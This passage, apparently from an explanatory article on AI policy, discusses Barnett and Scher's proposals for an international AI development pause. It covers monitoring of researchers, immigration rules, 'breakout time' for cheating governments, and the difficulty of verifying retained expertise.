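Barnett and Scher also ask whether governments should monitor experts, while protecting their privacy, and change immigration laws to attract them to countries that have joined the agreement. Many foreign researchers' visas depend on their jobs, so easier immigration could keep teams together if a pause ended those jobs. Monitoring might have the opposite effect, because some researchers would move to banking if staying in AI meant accepting inspections that people in banking don't face.

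### The price of keeping skills alive

Measures that keep researchers in practice also let a government that breaks the agreement restart quickly. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for how long a prohibited project would take to succeed once it began in earnest, and they want research on how to lengthen it, for example by dismantling the chip supply chain. A team that could rebuild the best old model six months after a lawful restart could probably do it as quickly for a government that cheated.

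Letting the experts disperse would lengthen breakout time, but it would also weaken the honest countries' ability to respond, which deters cheating in Gan's second model. The honest countries would be safest if every country's capacity fell together. That would be difficult to verify, because it is much easier for inspectors to count chips in a data centre than to find out whether fifty people are still practising.
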